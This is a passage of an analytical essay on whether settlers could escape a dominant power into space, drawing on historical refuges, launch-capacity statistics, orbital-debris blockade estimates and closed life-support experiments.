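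These groups fed themselves but still depended on outsiders. Palmares had blacksmiths (a Dutch expedition in 1645 counted four smithies in a single town of 220 buildings), but its people got guns by trading with Portuguese neighbours. The Boers bought gunpowder from traders and relied on the labour of Africans, including children their raiding parties had captured. Iceland had almost no timber suitable for large ships, so Icelanders came to depend on Norwegian merchants for contact with Europe.

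Minerva had no food or fresh water. The builders brought sand by barge to raise part of the reef above the waves, then put up a small platform and a flag. In space-settlement terms, it was an outpost supplied from outside that never had a permanent population.

### Farming to stay out of reach

The way people lived in the highlands of Southeast Asia may itself have kept rulers away. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James Scott (2009) calls this region Zomia, an area about the size of Europe that covers parts of seven countries. He argues that its peoples largely descend from those who, over two thousand years, fled the slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and wars of lowland states.

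Lowland rulers wanted their subjects to grow rice in permanent fields. The Bangkok Post's *the ultimate freedom*, a review of Scott's book, explains that rice grows above ground and ripens at a predictable time, so an official knows where and when to collect it. Hill farmers cleared a plot, used it for a few years and moved on. Many grew roots such as cassava, which can stay in the ground until needed, so a tax collector would have to dig up each one. They also lived in small groups that could split up, and spoke many languages. *Zomia (2010)*, an essay on the book, says that this variety made orderly administration almost impossible.

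Transport costs limited the lowland states too. Scott notes that a team of oxen eats the equivalent of its own cartload of grain before it has gone 250 kilometres over flat ground. If the oxen eat at a steady rate, then after *x* kilometres

share of the load left = 1 − *x* / 250

A team hauling a cartload of grain eats from the load as it travels, and half remains after 125 kilometres. If the team must also eat from the load on the way home, it can deliver grain only to places closer than that. Steep hills shorten the range further. An army that depended on carts could therefore occupy a nearby valley but not a distant ridge.

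Scott's critics doubt that all of this was deliberate. Shifting plots and small villages also suit steep, thinly populated land, whether or not a tax collector is nearby. Scott's explanation of why hill peoples were hard to rule is more secure than his claim about why they lived as they did. He does not extend his account much past 1950, because by then governments had the roads, telephones and aircraft to reach the hills.

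Space settlers could not easily copy these methods. Hill farmers could abandon a village and live in the forest for a season, but a space habitat holds its people, food and machinery in one sealed place, and its residents could not scatter into the vacuum outside. For anyone trying to tax or seize it, the habitat would be much more like a rice field than a patch of cassava.

### How outside rule arrived

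The Boers lost their independence after outsiders found valuable minerals on their land. Britain recognised the Transvaal's independence in 1852. It annexed the territory that became the Orange Free State in 1848, but gave it up in 1854 because governing it seemed to cost more than it was worth. Prospectors found diamonds in the region in 1867, and by 1871 Britain had annexed the main diamond fields over the Orange Free State's objections. It took the nearly bankrupt Transvaal in 1877, then restored its self-government in 1881 after losing a short war. In 1886, prospectors found the world's richest goldfield there.

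By the mid-1890s, railways connected the goldfield to the coast. When war broke out again in 1899, Britain used them to supply an army in which some 450,000 men eventually served. British commanders burned farms and confined civilians in camps, where about 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died. Historians still disagree about how far gold caused the war, but gold had turned a poor farming republic into the richest state in the region, which Britain could no longer ignore.

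The US government's first attempt to impose control on Utah went badly. In 1857 President James Buchanan, who believed the Mormons were in rebellion, sent about 2,500 soldiers to install a new governor in place of Brigham Young, the head of the church. Mormon raiders burned the army's supply wagons, and the soldiers had to spend the winter in the mountains. In the panic over the coming invasion, Mormon militiamen murdered about 120 migrants passing through Mountain Meadows. The two sides made peace in 1858 without a battle. Young gave up the governorship, Buchanan pardoned the Mormons, and the army marched through a nearly empty Salt Lake City.

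The church still dominated Utah after that, but the transcontinental railway opened in 1869 and cut a journey of months to about a week. Congress passed tougher laws against polygamy in 1882 and 1887. The 1887 law dissolved the church as a legal corporation and allowed the government to seize most of its property. In 1890 the church's president advised members to stop entering plural marriages. Congress also required Utah's constitution to ban polygamy forever, and Utah became a state on 4 January 1896.

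Jakobsson's *From Charismatic Power to State Power (2016)* describes how Norway acquired Iceland without invading it. Farmers could originally choose which chieftain to follow, but by about 1220 a few families controlled most of the country and had begun to fight one another. Rival leaders sought the Norwegian king's support and became his sworn men. After a battle in 1246, the two strongest, Gizur Thorvaldsson and Thord Sighvatsson, sailed to Norway and asked King Hákon to settle their dispute. By 1250, nobody could rule in Iceland without his backing. The king then played one lord against another until the chieftains and farmers accepted his rule, region by region, between 1262 and 1264.

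Under the terms Antonsson gives, Icelanders would pay tax and the king would guarantee transport and trade to the island. The earliest surviving copies of the agreement date from the fifteenth century, and some historians question whether they record what the parties agreed. If they do, Icelanders had fed themselves for almost four centuries and then gave up their independence partly in return for ships. Norwegian kings had some hold over Icelanders long before this. Around the year 1000, an earlier king arrested the prominent Icelanders he could find in Norway to make their countrymen accept Christianity.

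Brazil's slaveholders saw the very existence of Palmares as a threat. Google Arts & Culture describes their fear that it would inspire other runaways to form similar communities, and with every new arrival some planter lost a worker. In 1678 the governor offered peace if its people would move closer to the Portuguese settlements and hand back everyone who had not been born in Palmares. Their king, Ganga Zumba, accepted, but another leader, Zumbi, refused. Planters then re-enslaved many of those who had trusted the offer. *Palmares* (Lyons, 2024) recounts that the Portuguese besieged the last stronghold for 42 days in 1694. Its defenders tried to break out on the night of 5 February, and the Portuguese captured and sold more than 500 of them.

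If work were automated, a ruler would no longer worry about losing workers, but would still fear that an escape would set a bad example, because the people who stayed behind would know about it.

Plymouth lost its independence in 1691, when the Crown included it in the new charter of Massachusetts, its much larger neighbour. The Crown was reorganising New England after failing to rule the whole region as one dominion. Plymouth had about 7,000 people by then but had never obtained a royal charter, and its leaders could not raise the money to lobby for one in London. The Crown did not need to use force, because the colonists already accepted the king's right to decide how they were governed.

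Minerva's founders had a weak legal claim and no means of defence. They declared independence on 19 January 1972. The region's governments met in February and backed a claim by Tonga, about 260 nautical miles away. The king of Tonga arrived in June with a force of convicts. They took down the flag and destroyed the platform, according to Craib (2022) in *The Brief Life and Watery Death of a ’70s Libertarian Micronation*.

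Sources still disagree about whether the reef had been unclaimed. Waqanivala, in *The Spirit of Minerva*, cites a geographer who thinks that Tonga's 1887 proclamation of its borders covered the reef, but other accounts say it did not. Nobody seems to have cared much who owned the reef until outsiders arrived with barges. The reef has since become more valuable, because a state that owns it can claim the surrounding sea. The same geographer calculated that this would give Tonga about 194,000 square kilometres of water, and the BBC's *Tonga wants to swap islands with Fiji* mentions possible minerals on the seabed. Fiji disputes Tonga's claim to these waters.

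Better transport or newly valuable land largely explains what happened to the Boers and the Mormons, and transport also opened up the highlands of Southeast Asia. Britain annexed the Transvaal in 1900, fourteen years after the gold discovery, and the Mormons gave way on polygamy twenty-one years after the railway opened. Neither cause explains Iceland, where quarrels among the leaders gave the king a chance to take control, or Plymouth, which lacked a legal document. Similarly, cheaper rockets could make a remote space settlement easier to reach, a rich asteroid could make it worth taking, and divisions among the settlers might give an outside power a chance to step in.

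### What the groups kept afterwards

Some groups lost their independence but kept much of what they had left home to protect. Icelanders apparently disliked the new law code they received from the Norwegian king in the 1270s. The code that replaced it in 1281 was closer to the old Icelandic laws, even though the king was making the laws of his other lands more alike at the time. In 1302 the Icelanders also got the king to agree to give royal offices in Iceland to members of the old chieftain families. Iceland became a sovereign state again in 1918 and a republic in 1944.

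The Mormons gave up polygamy and their own political party, but kept their church and remained the majority in Utah. Plymouth's congregations worshipped as before, because most of Massachusetts shared their form of Protestantism. The Boers did even better politically. The peace treaty of 1902 promised them eventual self-government and allowed Dutch in schools and courts. It also put off any decision on votes for Black Africans until after self-government, which in practice left the decision to white voters. In 1910 Louis Botha, who had commanded Boer forces against Britain, became the first prime minister of a united South Africa. This reconciliation between Britain and the Boers left Black South Africans without political rights for most of the century.

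These groups got good terms partly because the outside power still needed them. Norway's king had too few officials to run Iceland without local families, and Britain wanted a stable South Africa that it did not have to garrison. The people of Palmares got no such terms, since the planters wanted them back as slaves. But Marc Hertzman, a historian at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has found that people kept living and fighting in the area for decades. He has also traced places named Zumbi hundreds of miles away, some of which refugees may have founded. Lyons mentions records of runaways still heading for the site of Palmares in 1746.

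A dominant power that governed through AI would not need local families in this way. It might still tolerate customs that did it no harm, but the settlers would have little to bargain with.

### How far the comparison reaches

Failed refuges leave few records, so any list like this one over-represents those that lasted. Before Palmares grew large, colonial forces quickly destroyed many hideouts of perhaps fifty people, according to History Today's *Zambi of Palmares is Beheaded*. Most of these hideouts have no known history. Even for Palmares, which had at least 10,000 people, every written account comes from outsiders, most of whom wanted to destroy it. The accounts differ on whether Zumbi escaped the final assault or was captured by the Portuguese that night, and on whether some 200 people who died at a cliff fell or jumped. The most successful refuges may also be missing from the list,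 because a group that nobody found would not appear in any archive.

Projects at sea have failed for the simpler reason that their vessels sank. In 1964 Leicester Hemingway, the novelist's brother, declared a republic on a bamboo raft off Jamaica, but a storm soon sank the raft. Another group of libertarians built a ship in New York State to carry them to a new country in the Caribbean. Craib reports that it capsized and caught fire at its launch, and that after repairs it sank in bad weather in the Bahamas. These projects resemble space settlement more than Iceland did in one respect, because the settlers had to build the surface they stood on.

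Unlike settlers in space, the historical refugees had breathable air wherever they went. Zhu and Haqq-Misra (2025), in *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?*, think history can offer useful solutions but warn against assuming that events in space will follow the same course. The Plymouth colony survived the deaths of half its settlers, but in a small space habitat, losing half the people who maintain the air supply could kill everyone else.

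Most of these refuges were also on land that already belonged to other people. Plymouth's colonists and their allies fought a war in 1675–76 that killed thousands of Native people, and they sold many survivors into slavery. The Boers took land from African kingdoms, and the Mormons settled among the Utes, Shoshone and Paiutes and displaced many of them. Iceland was the exception, though a twelfth-century history mentions Irish hermits who left when the Norse came. Antonsson says archaeologists have found no clear trace of them. Settlers on Mars would find no inhabitants to displace or to teach them how to grow food.

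The powers in these cases all had rivals or voters to contend with, so none was dominant in the sense meant here. Portugal had the Dutch to fight, the United States took Utah from Mexico, and British governments had to justify the cost of colonial wars to voters. These constraints gave refugees time. A power without them could turn its full attention to a settlement as soon as it had the means to reach it.

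## Who controls the way off Earth, and could it be closed?

The runaways who founded Palmares could walk there, and the Boers travelled in their own wagons. To leave Earth, people need a rocket, and only a few organisations have one that can carry passengers or heavy cargo. Launch denial means preventing others from leaving Earth, either legally or physically. A power that controlled the rockets could do this by refusing to carry people. It might also try to stop people who had their own rocket.

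### Who can launch people and cargo

Only Russia, the United States and China have put people into orbit on their own rockets. Russia's Soyuz and China's Shenzhou capsules each seat three. American astronauts usually travel in SpaceX's Dragon, which normally carries four. NASA also has its own larger rocket and capsule, which carried the Artemis II crew past the Moon in 2026, the first such trip since 1972 (OutRocket, *Humans fly past the Moon for the first time since 1972*, 2026). At four seats a flight, a thousand settlers would need 250 flights just to reach low Earth orbit.

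The United States also launches most of the cargo:

| Country | Launches, 2025 | Launches, first half of 2026 | Mass of its payloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 193 | 94 | 2,921 tons |
| China | 93 | 44 | 338 tons |
| Russia | 17 | 8 | 67 tons |

The launch counts come from three summaries by the analytics firm BryceTech: *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*, *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q1* and *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q2*. The payload masses come from Aviation Week, which sorts payloads by their owners' nationality. Other trackers' totals differ somewhat, but astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalogue, Jonathan's Space Pages, also puts the American share of 2025 tonnage at about 85%.

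SpaceX accounts for most of the American total. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, claims that the company has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit in every year since 2023. The share was lower in the second quarter of 2026, about 67% by BryceTech's figures, but one quarter is too short to show that the company's lead is shrinking.

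Starship, SpaceX's newest rocket, could widen that lead. SpaceX designed it to be fully reusable and to carry 100 to 150 tonnes. *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026) reports that it first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. The second orbital flight, on 13 November, released 26 satellites and circled Earth 14 times. The launch tower in Texas then caught the returning ship in its mechanical arms for the first time. *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the booster was lost after its engines stopped too early on the way down. Nobody has yet travelled in a Starship. NASA is paying for a version to land astronauts on the Moon, in 2028 at the earliest.

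SpaceX's rivals are catching up with its older rockets. The American firm Blue Origin landed the booster of its New Glenn rocket in 2025, according to the OECD. In July 2026 China recovered a booster for the first time, when a Long March 10B came down into a net at sea. *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone* (Billings, 2026) counts China, SpaceX and Blue Origin as the only operators of such rockets then. New Glenn and the Long March 10B still throw away their upper stages (Williams, 2026, *China Successfully Tests Reusable Long March-10B*). A private Chinese company, LandSpace, landed a booster in August, and the booster's nine engines have since passed their ground tests. *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests* (Chu, 2026) describes this as a step towards China's first reuse of an orbital booster.

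A NASA analysis that SpaceX cites put the historical average cost of reaching low orbit at about $18,500 per kilogram and the cost on SpaceX's Falcon 9 at about $2,700. Contrary Research warns that such comparisons can mislead because they mix rockets of very different sizes. Starship has no established price yet.

A thousand settlers who each needed ten tonnes of housing, machinery and supplies would need 10,000 tonnes in total, about three times what the world launched in 2025. Launching that much to low orbit at $2,700 per kilogram would cost $27 billion, and sending it further would cost more. Nobody could assemble such an expedition in secret, and it would depend on its carriers for years.

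### What a government could do

American law requires a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for any launch from the United States, and for launches abroad by American citizens and companies. The FAA checks safety and insurance, and the government can block a payload it thinks would endanger national security or foreign policy. Other spacefaring states have similar systems, since the Outer Space Treaty requires them to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. SpaceXChart's *S-1 Summary* lists launch licences and export controls among the things that could each pause SpaceX's operations.

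The FAA has stopped launches on safety grounds before. In July 2024 it grounded Falcon 9, the world's busiest rocket, for about two weeks after an upper stage failed. During a government shutdown in November 2025, it restricted commercial launches to night-time because too few air traffic controllers were at work. A hostile government could use the same powers to stop a ship carrying dissidents and give safety as the reason.

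Export controls make it hard for settlers to avoid these rules by buying a rocket and taking it elsewhere. A rocket that can reach orbit can also deliver a warhead, so governments treat the technology as a weapon. American companies need permission to send rocket parts or designs abroad, or to share the designs with most foreigners in the United States. About 35 governments coordinate their export controls through the Missile Technology Control Regime.

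India's experience suggests that controls on rocket technology delay a country more than they stop it. In 1991 India arranged to buy Russian upper-stage engines and the knowledge needed to make them. The United States imposed sanctions, and in 1993 Russia agreed to supply only finished engines. India first flew its own version successfully in 2014. A group of dissidents probably could not wait two decades, as a large country could.

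Governments also control the land rockets launch from. A large launch site needs fuel plants, heavy transport and a long stretch of empty land or sea under the flight path. In the late 1970s a West German company, OTRAG, tested rockets on land it had leased in Zaire. The Soviet Union and other governments objected, and Zaire made the company leave in 1979. A floating platform would avoid the need for a host country, and Sea Launch used one in the Pacific to launch satellites between 1999 and 2014. But the company still needed American licences because one of its main owners was American.

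Finally, a government can stop the passengers by cancelling passports, arresting organisers or forbidding engineers to travel. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country, but the later treaty that made this right binding allows exceptions for national security, and neither document requires anyone to provide transport.

For now, a customer refused a launch by one government can turn to another. In March 2022 Russia refused to launch 36 satellites for OneWeb, a company partly owned by the British government, unless Britain sold its stake. OneWeb lost the satellites, which were already at the Russian-run launch site in Kazakhstan. By the end of the year, India and SpaceX had launched other satellites for it. Settlers could do the same only while rival governments had rockets, and a dominant power would have no such rivals.

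### What a company could do

A rocket company can keep people on Earth by refusing to sell them a ticket, even if no law stops them from leaving. Airlines and railways in many countries must generally carry anyone who pays and follows the rules, but rocket companies have no such duty. They could turn away a group because it plans to compete with them, or because their owner or a government customer dislikes it.

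At SpaceX, Elon Musk would decide whether to close the way off Earth. The company's prospectus warns investors that he will control the outcome of shareholder votes and the election of the board. SpaceX also took over Musk's AI firm, xAI, in February 2026. The Space Review reports that SpaceX now spends most of its money on AI, although most of its revenue comes from telecommunications. If an AI company became a dominant power, it might therefore already own the main way off the planet.

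A monopolist might prefer to let people leave on its own terms, carrying only settlers who agreed to use its equipment or work off their fares. Those settlers could remain dependent on the company after leaving Earth.

Companies and governments can limit each other's control over the way off Earth. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk responded by announcing that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, but reversed his decision within hours. The government had no other American craft regularly taking crews to the space station, while SpaceX depended on the government for licences and much of its income. Settlers have some freedom to act while the company and the government need each other, but would have none if one took over the other.

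The two dangers also call for different remedies. Competition law, or a legal duty to carry passengers, would weaken a company's hold but not help anyone whose government refused them a licence. Nationalising the rockets would remove the owner's veto but give the state complete control. Settlers would be safest with several carriers in several countries, none of them able to block the others.

### How dangerous is debris to a departing rocket?

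A power could also try to block the way off Earth by filling orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse, examines how much debris it would take to stop rockets from leaving. Debris moves so fast that even a fragment a millimetre across can disable a spacecraft. Pieces between a millimetre and a centimetre are the most dangerous, because they can do serious damage but are too small to track.

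Moorhouse treats low orbit as a shell between 250 and 1,250 kilometres up, evenly filled with identical fragments. For a rocket passing through it,

expected collisions = *n* × *σ* × *v* × *T*

Here *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, *σ* is the area the rocket presents to them, *v* is their speed relative to the rocket, and *T* is the time it spends in the shell. He takes *σ* to be 100 square metres. A rocket climbing at 2 kilometres per second crosses the shell in 500 seconds. If every collision is fatal, the chance of getting through is *e*<sup>−*E*</sup>, where *E* is the expected number of collisions.

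He uses how often debris disables satellites to estimate today's danger to departing rockets. A typical satellite that could not steer would last between 1,000 and 10,000 years before a fatal hit. This implies that debris would destroy about one rocket in every two million launches. The risk is tiny because a departing rocket spends only minutes in a region where satellites stay for years.

The danger would grow if satellites began to break up in a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome, in which fragments from each collision cause more collisions. Moorhouse's pessimistic estimate for the aftermath is 0.005 expected collisions per launch, which is 10,000 times worse than today but would destroy only one rocket in 200. If the mass in orbit were also 50 times larger than he first assumed, the figure would be 0.25. About 78% of rockets would then get through, so each successful departure would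 require about 1.28 launches on average. People could therefore still leave Earth, although the cascade would wreck satellites in low orbit.

That conclusion applies to rockets that go straight through the debris. SpaceX plans to refuel Starships in Earth orbit before they leave for the Moon or Mars, which requires many tanker flights. A ship that waited in the debris zone for a month would be exposed for about 5,000 times as long as one that crossed it in 500 seconds, raising the expected number of collisions from 0.005 to about 26 even in the milder aftermath. Settlers might avoid much of this risk by refuelling below the worst of the debris, where air resistance clears fragments quickly, or well above it. But an accidental cascade could disrupt this way of reaching Mars long before it stopped rockets from leaving Earth.

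### How much debris would block launches?

Someone who wanted to stop launches could choose the most damaging material and send it up already in small pieces. Moorhouse imagines sand or metal pellets about a millimetre across. A kilogram of sand contains roughly a million grains of that size. Spread evenly through the shell, he calculates, they would give

expected collisions ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> × mass of debris in kilograms

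For 100 expected collisions, the formula requires about 590 million kilograms, or 590,000 tonnes. The note has almost the same number of kilograms but converts it to 58,000 tons, which is ten times too low. Its figure of 6,000 tons for ten collisions has the same mistake. A copy from June 2026 still gives both figures uncorrected.

A second inconsistency in the note makes the task look harder than it is. The formula depends on how far the debris moves relative to the rocket. For present-day debris, the note uses 10 kilometres per second for 500 seconds, or 5,000 kilometres. For deliberate debris, it uses 1,000 kilometres, which is only the length of the rocket's own path. Using 5,000 kilometres there too cuts the required mass to a fifth. The table assumes that a Starship carries 150 tonnes.

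| Calculation | Debris for 100 collisions | Starship loads | Debris for 10 collisions | Starship loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 58,000 tonnes | about 390 | 6,000 tonnes | 40 |
| With kilograms converted correctly | 590,000 tonnes | about 3,900 | 59,000 tonnes | about 390 |
| With the longer distance as well | 120,000 tonnes | 800 | 12,000 tonnes | 80 |

The last row is the most consistent version. The two errors partly cancel, so the answer is about twice the published one. For comparison, Jonathan's Space Pages puts the total mass of all payloads launched as of early 2026 at about 44,000 tonnes, including the Space Shuttles themselves.

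Far fewer than 100 expected collisions per launch would be enough for a blockade. If each launch faces *E* expected collisions, it takes about 0.69 × *e*<sup>*E*</sup> launches to have an even chance that at least one succeeds. With ten expected collisions, that is about 15,000 launches. On these assumptions, 80 Starship loads of sand would trap everyone who had only ordinary rockets.

At Moorhouse's rough current price of $1,000 per kilogram, 12,000 tonnes would cost $12 billion to launch. He expects prices to fall to about 2% of that in 15 years, which would cut the cost to $240 million. If he is right, cost alone would not prevent a rich company or a medium-sized state from launching that much.

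Keeping the debris in place would be harder. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, air resistance brings down fragments of one to five millimetres within days to months. If half the fragments fell every three months, the attacker would have to launch about 33,000 tonnes a year to maintain even the smaller cloud. That is roughly ten times what the world put into orbit in 2025. Debris at higher altitudes would last longer.

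### Could rockets get through anyway?

All these estimates assume that any grain that hits a rocket will destroy it. Moorhouse thinks this is far too pessimistic, mainly because of shielding. The International Space Station already uses Whipple shields, which have a thin outer sheet and a thicker wall some distance behind it. A fast fragment shatters or vaporises when it hits the sheet, and the debris spreads out before it reaches the wall, so no single point takes the full force.

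He considers a two-gram aluminium fragment, about a centimetre across, travelling at 10 kilometres per second. It carries as much energy as 24 grams of TNT. He calculates that a back wall 0.66 centimetres thick, behind a 20-centimetre gap, would stop it. His calculation leaves out the term for the fragment's mass in the formula he cites. Including it gives about 0.83 centimetres, still far less than the 4.6 centimetres a single solid wall would need.

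Covering a Falcon 9 with the solid wall would add about 75 tonnes to a rocket that weighs about 30 tonnes empty. The back wall of a Whipple shield would weigh about 13 tonnes. The rocket's tank walls, which are about half a centimetre thick, already provide much of that. Larger rockets would need less shielding for each tonne they carry, because volume grows faster than surface area.

The attacker would also have to choose between many small grains and fewer large ones. By Moorhouse's formula for a solid wall, about 0.4 centimetres of aluminium would stop a one-millimetre grain, so an ordinary tank might survive the debris he imagines. Engines, wiring and heat shields could be more vulnerable. If rockets had shields that stopped such grains, the attacker could switch to pellets a centimetre across. Each would weigh a thousand times as much, so the attacker would need 12 million tonnes instead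 of 12,000 to expect ten collisions.

Steering would help less. Operators can track objects larger than about five or ten centimetres and time the launch to avoid them, but they cannot see smaller fragments. A climbing rocket also has only minutes to react and can turn only slightly. Moorhouse still thinks the escaping rockets probably have the advantage, but he calls the note rough and does not know whether someone could design a material that passes through a Whipple shield without breaking up.

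He is also hopeful that other countries would notice in time. Thousands of tonnes of sand are hard to disguise as satellites, and launch companies already inspect what they carry. International inspectors could check payloads, much as they check nuclear facilities. These safeguards work only if somebody can act on what the inspectors find, and a dominant power could launch the sand openly. But that would wreck its own satellites in low orbit, and it would have easier ways to keep people on the ground.

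### Leaving first and closing the door

Debris would be more useful to someone who was not yet dominant. In Moorhouse's exclusive-access scenario, an actor first sends out machines that could grow into a totipotent settlement, probably robots able to gather energy and build industry. Its people on Earth then fill low orbit with debris. While the debris temporarily stops rivals from leaving Earth, the machines expand until their owner can keep those rivals out of space permanently.

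The plan has several weak points. The other powers could bomb the launch sites once they saw what was happening. They could also launch their own craft before the debris became too thick. Those craft would only need to disrupt the first mover's machines, which is easier than founding a rival settlement. Even if the blockade worked, the actor's people on Earth would face an angry coalition. Moorhouse points out that an actor strong enough to defeat that coalition could have taken over Earth directly.

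An attacker based on the Moon would be harder to reach, but would still need guided vehicles to put moon rock into low Earth orbit as debris. Leaving the Moon takes about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, against about 32 to reach low orbit from Earth. However, a rock that simply falls from the Moon swings past Earth and back out again unless it slows down. Repeated passes through the upper atmosphere could slow it enough in three to six months, but grains of sand cannot steer, and most would burn up or stay on the wrong path. The guided vehicles needed to carry the rock would limit the amount of debris, just as rockets do on Earth.

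Settlers fleeing a dominant power might be tempted to use the same method to blockade Earth and stop that power from following them. This would also trap everyone else they had left behind, including other dissidents. The blockade would work poorly against a power that could afford heavy shielding or already had machines in space.

### Attacking launch sites and rockets

Moorhouse did not analyse attacks on launch sites or on rockets as they climb, but he suspects they could be much more effective than debris. They would certainly need far less material. An accidental explosion in 2016 closed one of SpaceX's Florida launch pads for 15 months. In November 2025 a launch damaged Russia's only working pad for crewed flights, and Russia could not launch people again until it had repaired the pad.

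Settlers' launch sites would be as exposed to attack as the huge concrete bunkers that Germany was building to launch V-2 missiles in the Second World War. Allied bombers wrecked those bunkers. Germany then fired more than 3,000 missiles from mobile launchers, which Allied pilots almost never managed to destroy. A V-2 weighed about 13 tonnes, light enough for a mobile launcher, but a fuelled Starship weighs around 5,000 tonnes and needs a tower and a large fuel plant.

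A rocket is also easy to see and easy to break while it climbs. Satellites that watch for missile launches can detect its exhaust, and the rocket takes more than eight minutes to reach orbit. Its tanks are thin and full of fuel, and armour would leave less weight for passengers and cargo. Weapons in orbit would have a further advantage, because they could fire down while anything fired back from the ground had to climb against Earth's gravity.

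Orbital weapons would have to be numerous, since each one passes over a given launch site only briefly. If each could hit a rocket up to 1,000 kilometres away, it would cover about one part in 160 of Earth's surface, so roughly 160 evenly spread weapons would keep one within range of any site on average. Settlers could try to overwhelm them by launching many rockets together. To stop 50 rockets launched at once from the same place, the power would need about 8,000 weapons if each had one shot. SpaceX already had more satellites than that in orbit in March 2026, about 9,600. Settlers would find it much harder to obtain 50 heavy rockets than the power would to deploy that many weapons.

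A power that governed the launch site could stop a launch without weapons like these. American safety rules generally require rockets to carry a system that can destroy them if they go off course, and whoever controlled that system could also destroy a rocket that was on course. Police could arrest the crew, or officials could stop fuel deliveries. The best time to leave would therefore be before any power became dominant, while several countries still had rockets and reasons to oppose one another. People who had already reached the Moon or Mars would be past the blockade, but it would still cut off their supplies from Earth.

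## Could a settlement survive if Earth stopped supplying it?

Settlers who got past the launch sites would have to live on what they had brought and what they could make. Space stations are a poor guide to how they would fare. In *Systems Analysis of In-Space Manufacturing Applications for the International Space Station*, Owens and de Weck distinguish a mission's duration from its endurance, which is how long it must go without a delivery. The International Space Station has had a long duration but a short endurance, because cargo arrives every few months. According to *Integrated Logistics and Supportability Challenges of Sustained Human Lunar Exploration*, by Owens, Cirillo and colleagues, no crew had gone longer than 182 days without resupply as of April 2022. Three astronauts on China's Tiangong station set that record.

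### What settlers would have to make

Settlers need air, water, food, electricity, protection from radiation, medicines and spare parts. To be fully independent, they would also need the mines, chemical plants and workshops used to make the parts, and the machines that equip the workshops.

Growing food could take most of a settlement's electricity. The Moon has no air to block radiation from solar flares, so Quillette (2026) argues that lunar farmers would have to grow crops underground by electric light. A person eats about 2,500 kilocalories a day, as much energy as a 120-watt lamp uses in that time. If 1% of the electricity ended up as food, which is a rough guess, each person would need 12 kilowatts of constant power. A thousand people would need 12 megawatts, about a hundred times what the International Space Station's solar panels produce. Quillette expects thin-walled greenhouses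 to work in natural sunlight on Mars, though the sunlight there is less than half as strong as on Earth.

People would probably live underground too, to shield themselves from radiation. China's Chang'e 4 lander measured about 1.4 millisieverts a day on the Moon, and NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.6 on Mars. Without shielding, a settler would exceed NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in a little over a year on the Moon and in under three years on Mars. A few metres of soil would block most of the radiation, as long as the digging machines kept working.

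Medicines are harder to replace than soil. Researchers at Duke University found in 2024 that more than half of the medicines stocked on the space station would expire before the end of a three-year Mars mission. Some would still work after expiring, but making new ones takes a chemical industry.

### How well closed life support has worked

The International Space Station recovers 98% of its water, including water from urine, sweat and breath. NASA reports that the figure was 93 to 94% before engineers added a unit that dries the brine left over from urine. The unit cut water losses by about two-thirds.

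Oxygen is harder to recover. The station makes it by splitting water, which also produces hydrogen. A reactor then combines the hydrogen with carbon dioxide from the crew's breath to produce methane and some water. The station vents the methane, and half of the hydrogen goes with it, so there is never enough hydrogen to treat all the carbon dioxide. *Logistics Rates and Assumptions For Future Human Spaceflight Missions Beyond LEO* (Lynch, Goodliff and colleagues, 2023) gives NASA's conversion rates for each step, which imply that this process can recover about half of the oxygen a person uses.

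Plants could help a settlement recycle more of what it uses. The most ambitious test began in Arizona in September 1991, when eight people sealed themselves for two years inside Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare glass complex with a farm, a forest and a small ocean. They grew about 83% of their food, but lost an average of 16% of their body weight in the first year. Oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, roughly equivalent to being at 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich farm soil were using up the oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide, much of which the concrete walls absorbed before plants could turn it back into oxygen.

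Beihang University in Beijing got better results from a much smaller and simpler system. Its Lunar Palace 1 has living quarters and two plant cabins, with a floor area of about 160 square metres. In 2014, three volunteers spent 105 days inside, recycling all their oxygen and water and growing 55% of their food. Two teams of four then took turns living there for 370 days in 2017–18, and the university reported that the system recycled about 98% of the materials they needed.

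These trials show that a few people can live mostly on recycled air and water for a year or two. Both projects got their electricity from outside, and neither crew had to make its own pumps or lamps.

### Could settlers have children?

No human has conceived or given birth in space. In 1979, Soviet scientists flew male and female rats together for almost three weeks, but none of the females gave birth. On later flights, rats that spent part of their pregnancy in orbit gave birth to live young after landing. In 2021, Japanese researchers grew mouse embryos on the space station for four days, and many developed normally to an early stage.

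Those animals were weightless, whereas settlers would have a sixth of Earth's gravity on the Moon and a little over a third on Mars. Nobody has stayed on the Moon for much longer than three days, and nobody knows whether a child could grow up healthy in either place. A free-floating habitat could avoid the problem by spinning to imitate Earth's gravity.

### A year's supplies for a thousand people

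NASA's figures make it possible to estimate what a supplied outpost would need:

yearly resupply = people × daily use × 365 × (1 − share recovered)

Lynch and colleagues allow each person on a planetary surface 3.2 kilograms of water a day: 2.0 for drinking, 0.5 to rehydrate food, 0.4 for washing and 0.3 for flushing. The figures in the table are for an outpost assumed to recover 98% of its water and about half its oxygen, and to import all its food.

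| Item | Use per person per day | 1,000 people for a year, no recycling | With recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3.20 kg | 1,168 tonnes | 23 tonnes |
| Oxygen | 0.84 kg | 307 tonnes | 174 tonnes, delivered as water |
| Packaged food | 2.39 kg | 872 tonnes | 872 tonnes |
| Total | 6.43 kg | 2,347 tonnes | 1,069 tonnes |

Recycling cuts the total by more than half, and food then makes up over 80% of what remains. The food contains about 360 tonnes of water, enough to replace everything the recycling loses. An outpost that imported ordinary food would therefore need to import almost no water or oxygen, but it would starve if the food shipments stopped.

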